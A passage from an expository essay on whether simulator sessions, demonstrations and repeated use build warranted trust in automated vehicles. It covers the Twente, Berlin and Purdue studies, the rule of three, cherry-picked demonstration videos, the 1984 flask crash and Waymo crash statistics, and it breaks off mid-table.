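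The Berlin answers show that people can judge one ride separately from the technology in general. Riders rated how safe they had felt at an average of 4.42 out of 5, but their trust in automated vehicles averaged 3.29, a little above the middle of the scale. They seem to have recognised that they had not learned much about other automated vehicles from a slow trip with an operator on board.

### Trust without seeing the outcome

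Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, compared passengers' trust in an automated vehicle with the opinions of three of its engineers. The vehicle was a Renault Twizy, a small electric car that a Dutch research programme was adapting to drive itself around a university campus. It was not ready for road tests, so nobody had measured its reliability. Instead, the engineers looked at drawings of nine situations in town, imagined the finished car in each one, and rated its reliability from 1 (could not handle the situation safely) to 5 (could handle it perfectly).

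Sixty-two students and staff at the University of Twente then faced the same nine situations in a simulator. None of them had used an automated vehicle before. They began with five minutes of automated motorway driving to get used to the equipment. For each situation, they pressed a button on the steering wheel and the car drove through empty streets at 50 km/h until it came to, for example, a pedestrian at a crossing. The experimenter paused the simulation there and asked them to write down how sure they were, from 1 to 5, that the car could handle what came next, and why. The experimenter then started the next situation without telling them what the car would have done.

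| Situation | Passengers' trust (median) | Engineers' rating (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at a crossing | 3 | 4 |
| Stationary bus | 3 | 4 |
| Roadblock | 3 | 4 |
| Junction with a crossing lorry | 4 | 3 |
| Uphill road | 5 | 4 |
| Cones, a curve, another car, a roundabout (each) | 4 | 4 |

The passengers trusted the car less than the engineers did in three situations and more in two, and all five differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The passengers' written reasons suggest that they were judging how hard each situation would be for a human driver. They often trusted the car when they had a clear view of the road and doubted it when something could be hidden. At the junction, the engineers worried instead about whether the software would detect the lorry and apply the right-of-way rules.

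The engineers' ratings are a rough standard, because they come from three people who helped build the car and describe a finished version that did not yet exist. At the roundabout, the spread of the three scores fits only one set of whole numbers, 1, 4 and 5, so one engineer thought the car could not handle the roundabout safely and another thought it would do so perfectly. The passengers' median matched the engineers' median there, but it would be odd to call the passengers' trust well calibrated when the engineers disagreed so much.

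Walker and colleagues also measured general trust before and after the session, using seven statements. The average rose from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.019). None of the passengers had seen the car get through any of the nine situations. Up to the pause, a car that would have stopped for the pedestrian would have looked exactly like one that would have run him over, so the gain cannot have depended on how well the car handled these situations. If passengers came away with more trust in its ability to handle them, that extra trust was unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' test.

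The passengers had learned something about how the car handled ordinary driving, though. They had watched it hold its lane and keep to the speed limit, and a few wrote that it drove better than they had expected. Others disliked what they saw, and half of the 38 comments about unexpected behaviour concerned the small steering corrections the car made to stay in the middle of its lane. Walker and colleagues attribute the rise in trust to the car's predictable behaviour, and they may be right. Seeing a car drive steadily for several minutes is some evidence that it can.

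The experiment cannot exclude other explanations. The passengers may have trusted the car more because it had become familiar. Or they may have talked themselves into trusting it, since they had spent the session considering whether it could cope and in most situations had decided that it could. The questionnaire may also have had a slightly different subject the second time, because Walker and colleagues describe the first set of answers as trust in automated vehicles and the second as trust in "the vehicle".

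A control group would have helped decide between these explanations. Its members would have filled in both questionnaires and driven the simulator by hand in between. If their trust in automated vehicles had risen by 0.15, for example, only 0.08 of the 0.23-point gain would have come from riding in the automated car. If their trust had stayed the same, the whole gain would have come from the ride, although it would still be unclear how much came from evidence and how much from familiarity.

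### Whether the gain lasts

A session meant to prepare people for real cars is of little use if its effect fades within days. In *The first impression counts*, Hartwich, Witzlack and colleagues (2019) followed people from a simulator to a test track. Hunter, Konishi and colleagues report in *The Interaction Gap* that the 2019 study measured trust after the last simulator drive and again eight weeks later, just before a ride in a real automated vehicle. The two scores did not differ significantly.

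This suggests that an opinion formed in a simulator can last for two months, but it does not show whether the opinion was accurate. Hunter and colleagues point out that both the simulated and the real vehicle were completely reliable, so people who kept their trust had no reason to regret it. They would presumably have kept it for those eight weeks even if the real car had been less reliable, because they learned nothing about that car in the meantime.

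Hunter and colleagues ran a shorter test with a less reliable car. In a simulator at Purdue University, 25 people supervised a partially automated car that sometimes braked late and abruptly, and they returned a week later. Of the 17 people who gained trust during the first visit, 12 had lost some of it by the second. Of the seven who lost trust, six had regained some. The correlation between the change during the first visit and the change over the following week was −0.57. Hunter and colleagues infer that people "forget" part of the trust or distrust they gained and drift back towards their earlier opinion.

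Random error could produce almost the same result. People rarely answer a questionnaire in exactly the same way twice, even if their opinion has not changed. Someone who happens to score too high at the end of the first visit will appear to have gained trust during the visit and to have lost it during the week, because that one score counts towards both changes. If the three scores differ only by independent errors, each with variance σ², then each change has variance 2σ² and the two changes have covariance −σ². The correlation is therefore

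−σ² / 2σ² = −0.5.

Hunter and colleagues report a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.79 to −0.23, which includes this value. Trust may well fade between encounters, but the experiment could not establish this without a measure of the random error, for example from two questionnaires on the same day.

### Familiarity with robots and nanotechnology

None of the driving studies isolates mere exposure, since a passenger always sees the car do something. Experiments with robots come a little closer. In 2015 Jakub Złotowski and colleagues had people interact several times with robots that looked either human or like machines, and that either treated them kindly or did not. Repeated interaction alone made the robots seem less eerie, whatever they looked like. But how much people liked a robot depended mainly on how it treated them.

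If the same is true of cars, a few harmless rides could remove the strangeness of a steering wheel that turns by itself, whether the car is good or mediocre. That would fit the calmer words in Spain. How much people liked the car would depend more on what it did. The comparison is limited because the robots' kindness was a matter of manners, and Złotowski and colleagues did not test whether people could tell a competent robot from an incompetent one. An interaction also gives people more information than Zajonc's definition of mere exposure allows.

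Another test comes from nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Opinion polls in the 2000s found that few people knew much about it, but most of those who said they did expected its benefits to outweigh its risks. Some observers concluded that support would grow as awareness spread, an idea known as the familiarity hypothesis. The polls could not establish this, because people who already like new technology are more likely to read about it.

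Dan Kahan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, published in 2009, in which they gave some Americans a short, balanced account of the possible risks and benefits of nanotechnology and gave others none. Contrary to the familiarity hypothesis, the readers did not become more favourable as a group. Those who valued individual freedom and established authority became more favourable, while those who valued equality and community became more worried.

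The experiment does not predict how a ride will affect people's attitudes, because its participants only read about the technology, and a balanced text mentions dangers that a simulator session may never show. The experiment does give researchers a reason to be careful with surveys in which people who have tried automated vehicles are keener on them than people who haven't. Those who tried the vehicles may have done so because they were already enthusiastic.

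### Objections to the design and the researchers' reply

Most of the before-and-after results above, including those from Graz, Florida and the virtual-reality drive, lack a control group. Researchers can partly make up for this by comparing subgroups, which sometimes reveals a problem. If the repeated questionnaire alone caused a rise in the average, the rise should appear in the men in the Florida study as well as the women. But subgroups cannot replace a control group, because men and women may react differently to being questioned twice as well as to riding in the car.

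Participants can also often guess what the researchers hope to find from cues that psychologists call demand characteristics. A person who answers the same questions about trust before and after riding in a car that performs well can easily guess that the researchers hope trust will rise. Walker and colleagues told their participants that the study was about trust, and in Graz people answered questions about trust after every scene. Some of the Graz researchers worked for AVL, a company that develops technology for carmakers, and their paper treats more trust as a condition for the success of automated driving. There is no sign that the AVL employees influenced anyone's answers, but a participant who wanted to be helpful would have known that the researchers hoped for higher trust ratings.

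The word task that Tapia and colleagues used reduces this problem, because people saw it as a language exercise and were less likely to realise that it measured their feelings. The result was also more modest, which may be significant. People's words became calmer but not reliably more positive. One experiment cannot establish that demand characteristics inflate the gains in other studies, since word choice and stated trust measure different things.

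The staff can affect opinions more directly. In Berlin, one rider called the operator the "major reason" for a great experience, and another complained that she talked too much. A passenger may trust a shuttle partly because a competent person is standing next to her with a remote control, and she loses that reason if the shuttle later runs without an operator.

Another difficulty is that the participants were volunteers. The Berlin riders were visitors to a science festival who had chosen to try the shuttle, and fewer than a quarter of the 535 riders filled in the questionnaire. The passengers in Twente were 21 on average. In Graz, 35 of the 48 people whose answers the researchers analysed had at least a bachelor's degree. People who are frightened of driverless cars probably don't sign up to ride in one, so we know least about the people whose minds the researchers most want to change.

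Almost all acceptance experiments that use simulated exposure offer one system at one level of reliability, usually one that never has a serious failure. They can show that trust rises after a good ride, but not whether it would have risen after a worse one. Even with a control group and a representative sample, a study in which everyone rode in the same car couldn't settle whether simulated exposure builds warranted trust. Some experiments on repeated use do vary reliability.

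Researchers who want to increase trust reasonably reply to some of this by arguing that many people distrust automated vehicles for reasons unrelated to how well the vehicles drive, and that this distrust needs correcting too. The virtual-reality *Drive Right* study cites experiments in which people rated an automated car's performance below a human driver's although both drove identically. Tapia and colleagues cite similar research in which people held an automated system more responsible than a human driver for an identical accident. If automated cars turn out to be safer, people who refuse to use them for such reasons will have more accidents than they need to, and a pleasant twenty minutes in a simulator seems worthwhile to avoid that.

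The argument is right that distrust can be as unwarranted as trust. Someone who would refuse to ride in any driverless car, however safe, fails the same counterfactual test as someone who would ride in any of them. But a session that raises trust regardless of the car's quality only replaces unwarranted distrust with unwarranted trust.

It also matters in which situations trust increases. By the engineers' standard, the passengers in Twente were too doubtful about the pedestrian crossing and too confident about the junction, where a lorry was coming. A general increase in trust would have brought them closer to the engineers' view of the crossing but further from their view of the junction.

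## What a demonstration can show about reliability

In most of the driving experiments, people watched a car make no serious mistakes, which is some evidence that such cars drive well. Anyone can calculate how strong this evidence is, and for a session of ten or twenty minutes it is usually weak. It is weaker still when a presenter chooses which attempts people see. An imitation whose successes have no connection with the real car provides no evidence of the real car's reliability.

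### How much a run of successes proves

If a car fails on a fraction f of its rides, and each ride's outcome is independent of the others, the probability of n rides without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. A car that fails on one ride in ten has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten rides without a failure (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35), so about a third of the people who took ten rides in it would see nothing wrong.

To find out what a clean run rules out, statisticians ask how high f could be before the run became a surprise. By convention, a surprise is a result with a probability below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

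f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Ten flawless rides in a car are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent standard, with a failure rate as high as 0.26, or about one ride in four.

For longer runs there is a shortcut. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost the same as −f, so

f ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

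| Rides without a failure | Highest failure rate the run leaves open (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Showing that a car fails less than once in a thousand rides takes about 3,000 rides without a failure. If the car fails once, the number rises to about 4,700.

The 95 per cent means that someone who used this method on many systems would set the bound too low no more than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this car's failure rate lies below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the passenger knew beforehand. A passenger who started out thinking every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely should, after ten rides without a failure, put the chance that the eleventh fails at one in twelve. But most people would already guess that a company does not put a car on the road if it fails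 on a quarter of its trips, so ten good rides mostly confirm what they believed.

Drug safety researchers have the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three as the standard way to set an upper limit on the risk and says regulators require it. By this rule, a trial of 1,500 patients with no cases leaves open a risk of up to one in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of the claim "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

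Passengers on a demonstration ride may count it as a success even if a safety operator touched the brake just before the shuttle would have hit a bollard. To judge the shuttle's reliability, they would need to know how often the operator stepped in.

The calculation also holds only if each ride is an independent test. The shuttle that Classen and colleagues studied ran on a fixed route around an empty depot, so ten laps would have repeated much the same test. A vehicle that can complete the route once in good weather will probably complete it again, so later laps add little evidence, and none of them tests the vehicle at a busy crossing. Ten rides in ten different parts of town would be better evidence, but still a small sample.

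### When the presenter chooses which attempt to show

So far the passenger has seen every ride. In a filmed demonstration, she sees the one that the presenter kept.

Suppose a company wants to film its system doing a task, and the system succeeds on any one attempt with probability p. The company allows itself m attempts and publishes one that worked. Only m failures in a row would leave it with nothing to publish, so the chance that it has a success to show is

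1 − (1 − p)^m.

If a good system succeeds with probability p = 0.95 and a poor one with p = 0.5, the good system is 1.9 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt. A viewer who sees that success should multiply her odds that the system is the good one by 1.9. If each system gets five attempts, the poor one will produce at least one success 97 per cent of the time, so being shown a success should multiply her odds by only 1.03.

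The difference grows when a video contains several tasks, because the ratios multiply.

| Attempts allowed per task | Good system has a success to show | Poor system has a success to show | Evidence from one task | Evidence from ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 613 to 1 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 75% | 1.33 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 87.5% | 1.14 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 96.9% | 1.03 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

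A viewer who starts out undecided between the two systems should be 99.8 per cent sure she is watching the good one after seeing it succeed at ten tasks, each filmed at the first attempt. If the company had up to five attempts at each task and showed only a successful one, she should be 58 per cent sure, even though the two videos could look identical.

Viewers seldom know how many attempts the company made at each task, and even suspecting retakes makes a video much weaker evidence. Suppose our viewer thinks it equally likely that the company allowed one attempt per task and that it allowed up to five. Ten successes then favour the good system by about 2.2 to 1, which is much closer to the figure for five attempts than to the figure for one. A poor system would almost never complete ten tasks at the first attempt, so if it produced a perfect video, the company almost certainly used retakes.

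A live demonstration rules out retakes but still lets the presenter choose the tasks. Suppose a system always succeeds at half of the tasks people would give it and always fails at the other half. Overall, it is no better than the poor system above, but a presenter who knows which tasks it can do could show it completing ten in a row every time. A system that fails at random on one task in twenty is more reliable overall, yet it would get through ten tasks without a failure only 60 per cent of the time.

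Failures are more informative than successes. If a system fails its only attempt at a task, that is 10-to-1 evidence that it is the poor system. The riders who thought less of the shuttle's braking after their trip were responding to something the operators would presumably have left out if they could.

A chosen success is still good evidence that a system can do a task at all, which is often what people most want to know about a new technology. A system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will produce a success in five attempts only about 5 per cent of the time, so a viewer who sees a success chosen from five attempts can be fairly confident that the system is better than that. Before anyone had seen a car drive itself through a town, a single film of one doing so would have been important news, but it would have given viewers very little help in deciding whether to ride in one.

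### Edited videos and the theatre of use

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving itself through Californian suburbs to the company's offices. The video opened with text saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In January 2023 Reuters reported on sworn testimony about the video by Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's Autopilot software, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said the car had followed a route that the team had chosen and mapped in 3D beforehand, which customers' cars did not do. Drivers had intervened during practice runs, and a test car had hit a fence in Tesla's car park while the team was trying to show it parking with nobody inside. Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could buy in 2016.

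In December 2023, Google published a video in which its AI model Gemini seemed to watch a man draw a duck and play guessing games, talking with him as he went. A note under the video said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. The company told Bloomberg that it had given the model typed prompts and still images from the footage. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, replied to critics that the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened, and that the video was meant to inspire developers by illustrating what people might build with the model.

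According to both replies, the videos showed what was possible, and by the calculation above, a selected success can show that. But many viewers would have taken the videos as evidence of how the products behaved. Tesla's video also had a problem besides the number of attempts. The car in it had a detailed map of its route, so even an uncut record of every practice run would have shown a different system from the one on sale.

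Wally Smith, who studies how people interact with technology, found something similar in ordinary software sales. For a 2009 article, he interviewed experienced practitioners about the demonstrations companies give to large organisations. He called such a demonstration a "theatre of use". The presenter plays someone at work, and the audience watches a way of working that does not exist yet but might if they bought the software. The program on screen may be real, but the office, the customer and the urgent order are fictional. Smith compared these performances with the public displays of earlier scientists such as Robert Boyle and Michael Faraday, who also had to make something work in front of an audience.

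Presenters can be quite open among themselves about using demonstrations to sell. In *Demo or Die*, Wagner and Capucciati (1996) described how they designed a demonstration of NEO, a system for building software sold by the American company SunSoft. They called the demonstration primarily a marketing tool rather than a product, and they discussed its story as well as its visual design. This isn't dishonest, since a buyer needs to imagine using a system before she can decide whether she wants it, and a story helps her do so. She will need other evidence to find out how often the system breaks down.

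### The train and the nuclear flask

In the best-known public demonstration of reliability, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) crashed a train into a steel flask of the type that carried spent nuclear fuel. On 17 July 1984, a 140-tonne locomotive pulling three carriages hit the 48-tonne flask at about 100 miles an hour as it lay across a test track in Leicestershire. The flask held steel bars in place of fuel. More than 300 reporters and photographers watched from the site, and hundreds of millions of people saw the crash on television.

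The board had already tried to reassure people with smaller demonstrations, including a drop test that March, but according to Discover these did not convince the public. In *Crash!*, Collins and Pinch (2002) quote the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, speaking to the cameras straight after the collision. He said the public had refused to take the experts' word and had asked to "see you actually do it". The board had now done it, he said, and he could not think of anything else that would convince them.

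The flask lost little or no pressure. Tso, Vince and Young (2007), in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, report that the engineers had filled it to a pressure of 0.69 megapascals and measured 0.688 afterwards. If the difference was real and not a gauge error, the flask had lost about half a litre of water, too little to matter even if it had been carrying fuel.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, used the crash as an example in a 1988 article, *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*. Scientists do an experiment to find something out, and may argue for years about what the result means. In a display, people who believe they already know the answer show it to others, after practising or preparing until they can expect it to work. Collins argued that the board presented a display as though it were an experiment. Viewers thought they were seeing for themselves whether the flask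 was safe, but they depended on experts to tell them whether the flask and the crash were the right ones for the test. He described how Greenpeace, an environmental group with its own experts, disputed both.

The board's own documents support the first part of Collins's argument. The brochure it gave its guests, CEGB's *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), describes the crash as a demonstration of the board's confidence. An accompanying data pack contains a timetable of the collision, from first contact until everything came to rest. Engineers had derived it from computer calculations and collisions with scale models. In all these model tests, the flask had stayed intact and had not leaked.

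The millions of viewers therefore saw the end of a long selection process. If the models had burst, the board would have been very unlikely to invite television crews. A flask was unlikely to break open on live television whether the design was good or bad, because a bad design would probably have failed earlier, in private. Most of the evidence for the flask came from the four years of engineering that ended with the crash.

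But the crash was also evidence that the board was confident in its flask. It took place in front of the press, and Tso and colleagues note that the team knew it had only one attempt. An organisation that doubted its flask would have been foolish to take that risk. The board's confidence had some basis, because its calculations and models could have shown that the flask would fail. A viewer who knew about that work had good reason to be impressed, while one who knew only that a train had hit a flask was relying on the board to have chosen a severe enough test.

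The train crash was less severe than it looked. International rules required such flasks to survive a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding surface. To most people that drop looks far milder than a train crash, but its peak force is higher. The engineers had calculated that a train would exert about half that force, because the front of a locomotive crumples. They measured about 40 per cent, or 29 meganewtons against 75.

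The crash also tested the flask against only one kind of accident. In a survey of the railway routes, the engineers had identified other dangers, including rock faces, tunnel mouths, and bridges from which a flask could fall. Of the 77 bridges they visited, 55 were higher than nine metres, and the highest was 50 metres. The engineers used ten years of accident records to estimate the likelihood of such accidents. They expected a crash like the staged one about once in 75,000 years, and put the chance of the worst kind of fall onto rock at about one in a hundred million per year. These estimates, which viewers could not have learned from watching the crash, are much stronger evidence than the film that the flasks were safe.

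Collins and Pinch discuss a second crash from the same year. American agencies crashed an airliner by remote control to show that a fuel additive would prevent a fireball. The plane came down off its planned line, hit steel posts placed to cut open its wings, and burned. Supporters of the additive could reply that the test was unfair because the crash had not gone as planned. If there had been no fire, few of them would have raised the departures from the plan. People who use a demonstration as proof tend to examine its conditions only when they dislike the result.

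### What a simulator session says about a real car

The flask engineers used imitations too, and they checked when an imitation could be trusted. Before relying on small models, they worked out which quantities had to match for a model to behave like the full-sized flask, and found that some could not all match at once. For example, a small model stretches faster on impact than a large flask, and gravity does not shrink with the model. The engineers therefore dropped flasks at half, quarter and eighth scale, and later at full scale, to check that the differences did not matter. The differences did not matter for the solid body of the flask. But when the engineers tested plate structures that buckled or tore, the small models deformed less than the full-sized ones, so relying on the models would have meant overestimating the structures' strength.

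A driving simulator for passengers usually has a different purpose, to give them the experience of riding in an automated car. Researchers can do this with a script or a film, as they did in Graz and Spain. The simulated car then stops for a child whether the real car would stop every time or half the time. In the terms used above, success in the simulator has a probability of 1 whether the real car is good or poor. The ratio is therefore 1 to 1, however many simulated rides a passenger takes.

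Success in a simulator is evidence about a real car's reliability only if three conditions hold. The simulator must run the software that drives the real car, so that a fault in the software can cause a failure in the simulation. It must also give the software realistic input, because a program that recognises every cleanly drawn pedestrian may still miss one through the glare on a wet windscreen. Finally, the mix of situations must resemble the mix on real roads, or the testers must know the real mix so that they can correct for the difference.

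Representative situations are probably the hardest of these to achieve. Suppose the car's software never fails in any situation the programmers included in the simulator. The situations they left out come up on one real ride in 500, and the software fails on half of those rides. The car will then fail on one real ride in a thousand, and no number of simulated rides will reveal it. After a million simulated rides without a failure, the rule of three still gives a very small upper bound on the failure rate, but that bound applies only to simulated rides.

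Developers run their real software in simulators. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one driver or the other. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 per cent. This is evidence about the real system, since a worse program could have done worse. However, people had caused every crash in the set, so it would not include mistakes that a computer might make but a person rarely would.

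A scripted session can show a passenger how the car announces a turn or asks her to take over, and if the designers have copied those features accurately, she learns something true. It can also show her what the car is supposed to do when a child is in the road. She may then reasonably feel less nervous and more interested. If she also concludes that the real car will stop, she is trusting the people who wrote the script, because the session doesn't test the real car.

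### A passenger's trips and a fleet's record

Riding in a real driverless car avoids the problem of imitation, but a ride is far too short to show that the car is safe. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the American research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 is about 2.75 (hundred million miles). A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

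Real fleets have crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive before their death rate could be measured to within 20 per cent. At the 95 per cent level, the uncertainty in a count of x rare events is about 1.96/√x of the count. For this to equal 0.2, x has to be (1.96/0.2)², or 96. At the death rate of human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

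Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles without an injury could be enough to show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had covered 1.3 million miles at the time. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars, and would need other methods.

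It is unclear how well other methods can replace experience on the road. Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues that regulators cannot, in principle, calculate how reliable a new aircraft will be. Their calculations have nevertheless worked in practice, which he attributes to ways of managing reliability that are particular to aviation. If he is right, regulators of other technologies can't assume that similar calculations will work for them.

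By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 841 fewer crashes. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The company takes its crash data from reports it must file with the federal road safety agency, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

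Compared with this record, a year of one passenger's commuting provides little evidence about safety. A passenger who rides ten miles each working day travels about 2,500 miles a year. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, so her chance of a year without an injury crash is 99.8 per cent in a Waymo and 99.1 per cent with an average human driver. A year without an injury crash is therefore evidence that her car is the safer kind by only 1.008 to 1. She would have to commute for about 83 years without one before the evidence reached 1.9 to 1, the strength of a single honest success in the earlier comparison.

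Long before then, she would notice signs such as hard braking, hesitation at junctions or passing close to a cyclist. These are more common than crashes, and she can learn something about crashes from them if the cars that do them more often also crash more often. But how smoothly a car drives doesn't always match how safe it is, so she needs the fleet's figures to know the crash rate itself.

The figures also show where the cars do best, which a single percentage would not. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear collisions, they had 88 where human drivers would have had 169. These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault, so other drivers may have caused some of the 88. Still, a passenger with well-calibrated trust would expect a much larger advantage at junctions than in a queue of traffic.

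The human crash rate also varies widely. Human drivers had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts its comparison for where in each city its cars drive, but it can't yet adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. It also has to estimate how many human injury crashes are never reported to the police. These adjustments could move the 82 per cent up or down, but only a very large error would remove the advantage.

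Outside researchers have also found an advantage. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but their rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a later period and leave out minor collisions, so the two results may both be correct.

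Even a record this long is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths, so Waymo does not publish a separate one. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, and with such small numbers a real difference is hard to tell from luck. The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo points out that recent miles make up most of the total and that it assesses each new version separately before release. Still, a faulty update could make the next version worse than the average of all earlier ones.

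The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has not driven enough on freeways to include them. The 82 per cent figure therefore does not show how the cars handle freeway hazards, such as a stretch closed for construction.

A car can be very safe in common situations and still behave badly in a rare one. For example, a car might drive well in ordinary freeway traffic but not recognise a new construction closure. If one in 2,000 freeway rides includes a new closure, a passenger who takes a hundred such rides has about a 5 per cent chance of encountering one. The other 95 per cent of passengers would have a hundred good rides without seeing how the car handles a closure.

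## Whether trust follows reliability during repeated use

A commuter cannot learn a car's crash rate from her own trips, but she can learn about errors that happen often. Someone using an automated adviser that is wrong one time in four has a 94 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake in its first ten pieces of advice (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Experimenters who study how trust responds to reliability therefore tend to use systems that err often. Some change the error rate during use, and others give each group a different rate. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes varying reliability in this way as the typical test of whether trust is appropriate, with people's reliance on the system as the usual measure.

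### Systems that improve or get worse

Researchers at Dalhousie University had people do a simple visual task with an automated adviser whose reliability changed over 300 trials. For one group, it rose from 50 to 100 per cent. *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, the university's public summary of the research, reports that this group's trust fell throughout the 300 trials, even after the adviser had stopped making mistakes.

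*Trust With Increasing and Decreasing Reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) reports the other results. In a second group, the adviser's reliability fell from 100 to 50 per cent, and trust started high and then fell, as it should have. In a further experiment, the adviser's reliability rose from 70 to 100 per cent, and trust rose.

Memory of an adviser's early mistakes is not enough to explain why participants' trust never turned upwards. It might make people slow to notice an improvement, but it would only delay the recovery in their trust. If reliability rises steadily from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 trials, the adviser's average across all of them is 75 per cent. A user who starts out expecting 90 per cent, and gives that expectation as much weight as twenty trials, would reach her lowest estimate, about 63 per cent, after some 80 trials. By the end, her estimate would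 have risen to 76 per cent.

The Dalhousie researchers suggest that people soon learned to ignore the adviser, because their own judgement was better, and then stopped checking whether it was right. Nobody told them how the adviser was performing, so anyone who had stopped checking could not find out that it had improved. Ignoring the adviser was sensible while it was right half the time, but these people went on distrusting it after it improved.

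Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues also found that people adjust their trust to a system's accuracy, with trust rising above about 70 per cent accuracy and falling below it. That threshold probably depends on the task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic view that people hand over a task when they trust the automation more than they trust themselves. An adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time may be worth having for a difficult visual judgement, but a self-driving car that handled only 70 per cent of junctions correctly would be unsafe.

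People can learn how an AI's confidence relates to its accuracy, even when the relationship is counterintuitive, if they find out whether its answers were correct. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants had to predict whether an AI's answers were correct from the confidence it reported. Some saw an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and others saw one that was less accurate when it reported more confidence. In every condition, their predictions improved over repeated trials. This may differ from the Dalhousie result because these participants' whole task was to judge the AI, so they could not ignore it.

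### Three levels of reliability in a simulated car

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, gave 30 people sixteen short rides on a foggy road in a simulator. As the car approached a junction, a screen showed whether the system had detected an obstacle, along with a suggestion to brake or drive on. The person had seven seconds to choose. The suggestions were always right for ten people, right three-quarters of the time for another ten, and right half the time for the rest.

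| Correct suggestions | Average trust (1 to 5) | Suggestions followed | Self-rated awareness of the situation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.05 | 100% | 2.74 |
| 75% | 3.40 | 76% | 3.05 |
| 50% | 3.09 | 52% | 3.26 |

Trust was higher where reliability was higher, as the counterfactual test requires. However, participants did not have to discover the reliability for themselves, because before every ride they read a text that described roughly how reliable the system was. In the middle group, for example, the text described either a relatively high chance of success or a relatively low chance of failure. Li and colleagues tested whether this wording mattered and found no significant difference between the two versions.

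The researchers also told participants that each ride used a different system from a different supplier, so that earlier rides would not influence the next rating. Participants who believed this could judge each system only from its description and a single ride. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people use information about reliability, but weak evidence about how fast they would learn a system's reliability from experience.

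Participants could see the road for themselves, so the close match between how often they followed suggestions and how reliable the system was may not reflect their trust in it. They made the right choice on 98 per cent of rides, so they must have followed most of the good suggestions and rejected most of the bad ones. In the group with the perfect system, someone who checked every suggestion would have made the same choices as someone who checked none. One woman in that group said she had virtually stopped looking at her surroundings by the last few rides, but her choices would not have shown this unless the system made a mistake.

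Li and colleagues also report slightly more trust on rides designed around a possible false alarm than on rides designed around a possible miss (3.57 against 3.46). They give the same test statistic for this difference as for the wording difference but call only this one significant, so this result deserves little weight.

### After a malfunction

In many driving experiments the car makes only one or two mistakes, so researchers can track how each one affects trust. In *The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019), 31 people played Tetris while a simulated car drove itself on a motorway. The car overtook other vehicles, and after each manoeuvre the researchers paused the simulation to ask about trust. Halfway through, 16 of the participants experienced a malfunction in place of one overtaking manoeuvre. The car warned them, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

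In a second experiment with 47 people, the researchers told some of them beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and cause a malfunction. They also let these people experience a malfunction in practice.

| Group | Trust before the malfunction (1 to 7) | Directly after | At the next rating | At the last rating in this part of the drive |
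|---|---|---|---|---|
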